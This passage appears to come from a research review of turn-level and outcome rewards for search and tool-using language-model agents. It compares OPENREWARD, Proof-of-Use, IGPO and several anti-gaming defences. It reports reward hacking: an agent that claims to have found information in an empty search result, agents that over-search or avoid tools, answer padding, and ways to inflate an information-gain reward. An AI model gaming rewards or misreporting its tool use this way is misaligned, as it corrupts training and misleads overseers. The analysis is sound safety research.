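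Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, tested a different safeguard. Their agent is itself a reward model. It reads two long answers to a question, searches Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature for evidence, and chooses the better answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 27,000 pairs. The reward is

total = judgment + 0.5 × tool score, if the judgment is right

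total = 0, if the judgment is wrong

where the judgment scores 1 or 0, and the tool score is 1 for choosing the right tools and 0 otherwise. The researchers also trained one agent without the tool score and another that earned the tool score whether or not its judgment was right.

| Rollout | Judgment only | Tool score if judgment is right | Tool score always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right judgment, right tools | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
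| Right judgment, no tools | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong judgment, right tools | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong judgment, no tools | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent rewarded only for its judgment wrote shorter responses, avoided the tools and judged less accurately. The agent that always earned the tool score searched far too much, in training and in testing. Hu, Shi and colleagues attribute this to rewarding tool use that didn't help the agent reach the right judgment. With the condition on the tool score in place, the agent neither avoided the tools nor searched too much. Doubling the weight of the tool score made no significant difference.

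The ablation reports the two failures from training curves, without accuracy scores, so it is hard to tell how much each one hurt performance. The task also gives the agent an unusually strong incentive to be lazy, because a guess between two answers is right half the time. A search agent that has to name a town in Mississippi would rarely guess correctly.

The condition removes the reward for tool use in failed rollouts, but it doesn't test whether the tool contributed to a success. An agent that already knows which answer is better can call the right tool, ignore the result and still earn the extra 0.5.

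### Tool calls for show

Agents that are rewarded only for format and a correct answer also call tools without using the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. They tested the DeepResearcher agent by replacing the content of a search result with the single word "content". The agent wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next step. The paper prints one example and reports that the pattern held across queries.

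No turn reward was involved. The training reward combined correct format with a correct answer, so the agent had to write well-formed calls but had no reason to read the results as long as it answered correctly.

The researchers also retrained DeepResearcher with their own agent's larger set of tools. Web searches then made up 94.6 per cent of its tool calls, and it almost stopped opening the pages it found. They regard this as further evidence of hacking, but the agent could equally have come to prefer the tool that worked best early in training, which is poor exploration but doesn't exploit the reward. With the extra tools, it answered 60.2 per cent of questions correctly on average over the seven test sets, against 61.8 per cent for the original, according to a judge model.

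#### How the remedy works

The remedy is a set of extra rewards for using evidence. After each tool response, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the documents that helped. Three scores are then averaged into one reward for the rollout:

- **Citation.** Each statement earns 1 if it is well formed, cites documents only when it calls the results helpful, and cites only documents that exist. Otherwise it earns −1.
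- **Sensitivity to evidence.** The program picks one step and changes the documents. If the agent had called them helpful, the program replaces the cited ones with irrelevant text and rewards the fall in the agent's probability of saying "yes". A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.85 earns only 0.05.
- **Answer.** A judge model scores how well the cited documents support the answer, and another score measures whether it is correct. Early in training most of the weight is on support. It shifts towards correctness as the agent improves.

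The first score is easy to satisfy, since an agent can cite any document that exists. The second is harder to fake because the agent has to respond to the documents' content. But when the agent has called the results unhelpful, the program inserts a passage that a language model wrote to look relevant and rewards the agent for becoming more likely to say "yes". The passage need not be true, so this reward may teach the agent to trust plausible text.

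With these rewards, the agent averaged 67.4 per cent over the seven sets, 7.2 points above the retrained DeepResearcher. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered the original DeepResearcher's score on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, by 7.1 points and this agent's by 1.7.

The rewards may not account for all of the improvement, because the agent first learned to imitate rollouts written by GPT-5 and DeepResearcher did not. After imitation alone the agent scored only 41.9 per cent, so reinforcement learning clearly helped. But the ablations don't include an agent with the same imitation training and an ordinary outcome reward.

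### How gaming differs under the two kinds of reward

Outcome rewards can therefore lead an agent to search too little, as in the Hu, Shi and colleagues experiment, or to search only for appearance. *SAAS* (2026), a paper on search agents that stop at the right time, also reports severe over-searching under outcome rewards. An agent can also answer from memory, which is why some of the correct answers that Liu and colleagues examined had no support in the search results.

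These faults do less damage than those of the chemistry agent, because an agent rewarded for its final answer usually has to answer correctly to earn the reward. It may give an unsupported answer or run needless searches, but an agent rewarded only for making calls can score highly without answering at all. The exception is a faulty check on the answer, such as the one that the *R1-Searcher* model satisfied by padding its answers.

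When a system rewards both individual turns and the final answer, the risk of gaming depends partly on how much reward a failed rollout can earn. In Wei and colleagues' scheme, searches alone always earn less than a right answer, but IGPO sets no such limit on its raw information gains.

### IGPO's claim to resist gaming

Wang and colleagues nonetheless claim that IGPO's reward, the rise in the probability of the gold answer, is "not subject to reward hacking". Their evidence is that agents trained on this reward alone did slightly better on average than GRPO agents trained on the outcome. They argue that if the reward were badly designed, training would have collapsed quickly without an outcome reward to stabilize it.

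This rules out the worst kind of failure, at least for the length of training tested, because an agent that had learned to accumulate gains and neglect its answers would have scored far below GRPO. But an agent can partly game a reward while its accuracy rises, and comparing average accuracy can't detect that.

The design of the reward is a better argument against gaming. Before normalisation, a search that leaves the probability of the gold answer unchanged gets no reward, so an agent can't benefit from repeating it. The agent also can't benefit from seeming ignorant at the start, because every rollout for a question begins with the same score. The update treats the gain in probability as a fixed number, so it doesn't directly train the model to give the gold answer a higher probability.

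One possible but untested route to unearned reward is spurious association. On the fragrance question, a search for towns in Mississippi would probably make the gold answer, "McComb, Mississippi", more likely without helping to identify the singer. The agent never sees the gold answer, so it couldn't aim at it, but it could learn habits that raise its reward on average, such as searching for lists of typical answers.

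The agent can also raise its score through its own writing. IGPO computes the score from the whole rollout so far, including the agent's reasoning. If an agent lists ten candidate answers before it searches, and this raises the probability of the right one from 0.001 to 0.1, the gain for a one-token answer is 4.6. That is far more than the combined gain from the three searches in the earlier worked example, even though the agent has gathered no evidence. IG-Search avoids this problem because it changes only the retrieved passages when it measures the gain.

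A rollout that Wang and colleagues print suggests that retrieving a passage that names the answer doesn't always raise the answer's probability. The question asked which of two films, *College Lovers* or *The Dixie Flyer*, had the younger director. The right answer was *College Lovers*, but the first search, which returned that film's release date, earned −0.80. The second search looked up the directors' birth dates and earned 0.42. The agent then reasoned that the man born earlier was the younger, and gave the wrong film. The second search was useful and earned a positive turn reward, but an outcome reward would have penalized it.

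The researchers' test with Gemini 2.5 Pro can't settle whether turn rewards invite gaming, because it covered only correct answers. Misleading gains would be easiest to see in rollouts that earned high gains but ended in a wrong answer. A more direct test would check whether the passages in those rollouts supported the gold answer.

The needlessly long queries in IG-Search also give some reason for doubt. They came from a flaw in how Liang and colleagues first divided the gain, and IGPO divides it differently, but they show that an agent can game a reward based on the gold answer's probability.

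### Comparing the defences

Researchers have tried five main defences. The table compares what each does about a useless extra call and a wrong answer.

| Defence and example | Useless extra call | Wrong answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision term (Dariani and colleagues) | Loses 0.29 after three correct calls | Can still earn full reward if only calls count | Needs a list of correct calls |
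| Condition on the outcome (Hu, Shi and colleagues) | Can still earn the bonus if the answer is right | Earns no bonus | Gives no signal when every answer in a group is wrong |
| Penalty-only checks (Wang, Friedland and colleagues) | Loses reward if it breaks a rule | Earns nothing from the checks | Miss any trick that no rule describes |
| Cap (Wei and colleagues) | Earns nothing or loses a little | Earns less than a right answer | Normalisation can cancel it |
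| Potential-based shaping | Earns nothing if the potential stays the same | Earns the same shaping total as a right answer | Needs a potential that returns to a fixed value at the end |

#### Precision terms

A precision term is the most direct way to limit excessive calls, but it also discourages an agent from correcting its mistakes. In one published rollout, the chemistry agent had to convert a compound's identifier into a structural formula and then compute two properties. It misspelled a parameter's name, got an error message and repeated the call correctly. If all its other calls were right, the failed one would have lowered its reward from 1 to 0.71.

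Open search seldom has a list of correct calls, because many queries can find the same fact. StepSearch's redundancy penalty serves a similar purpose to such a list, but it also penalizes an agent for checking a result.

#### Conditions on the outcome

Giving turn rewards only when the final answer is correct protects best against an agent that neglects its answer. It also removes much of the benefit that supporters expect from turn rewards, because groups in which every attempt is wrong again give no signal, and TSPO's turn rewards worked best in those groups.

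Jin and colleagues tested the opposite condition, giving a retrieval reward only when the answer was wrong. This can teach an agent to search on questions it can't yet answer, but it also reduces the difference in reward between right and wrong answers.

#### Penalties

The checks in Lean4AgenticRL can only subtract reward, so they give an agent no new reward to game. Without them, the agent repeated commands that filled its context and made its responses longer but didn't help solve the task.

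A penalty on every search is much less precise. *SAAS* reports that a fixed penalty reduced the number of searches but also lowered accuracy, and that training collapsed at a late stage. The agent had learned to skip searches it needed. The model also learns some answers during training that it once had to look up, so a penalty that suits the start of training may not suit the end. This may be why accuracy depended so much on the size of the penalty in the experiments by Wei and colleagues.

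#### Caps

A cap limits the total that an agent can earn from extra rewards. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains agents for long searches, caps its bonus for tool calls and gives it only for right answers. A right answer earns 0.9, plus 0.5 per cent of that for each tool call, up to 30 calls, and a wrong answer earns nothing. It rewards tool calls because a keyword search engine may need several differently worded queries to find the evidence.

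The bonus is only 0.0045 per call, but GRPO's normalisation can magnify it. If GRPO trains on two rollouts that both answer correctly, one after 5 calls and the other after 30, their rewards of 0.9225 and 1.035 become advantages of −1 and 1. The model would then learn to make 25 more calls as strongly as it would learn to prefer a right answer to a wrong one. *LexiHorizon* also penalises repetitive rollouts, which should limit this, but an agent could still avoid the penalty by varying its useless queries.

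Normalisation has the same effect in all-wrong groups, as in TSPO and Lean4AgenticRL, so a cap keeps extra rewards secondary to the reward for correctness only when a group contains both right and wrong answers.

#### Potential-based shaping

Shaping is the only defence with a proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged, though the proof doesn't cover IGPO, which keeps its final potential. An agent can't collect reward by going back and forth between states, since it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Shaping also doesn't require a list of correct tool calls. But it doesn't stop an agent from gaming the outcome reward, which remains the objective.

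#### Measuring gaming

Most papers on turn rewards report accuracy, and readers must infer from it whether gaming occurred. The work on tool calls for show suggests also corrupting the search results at test time to see whether the agent notices. An agent that relies on its searches should lose accuracy or search again, while one that searches for show should answer as before. Researchers could run this test on agents trained with and without turn rewards, and it needs no new training.
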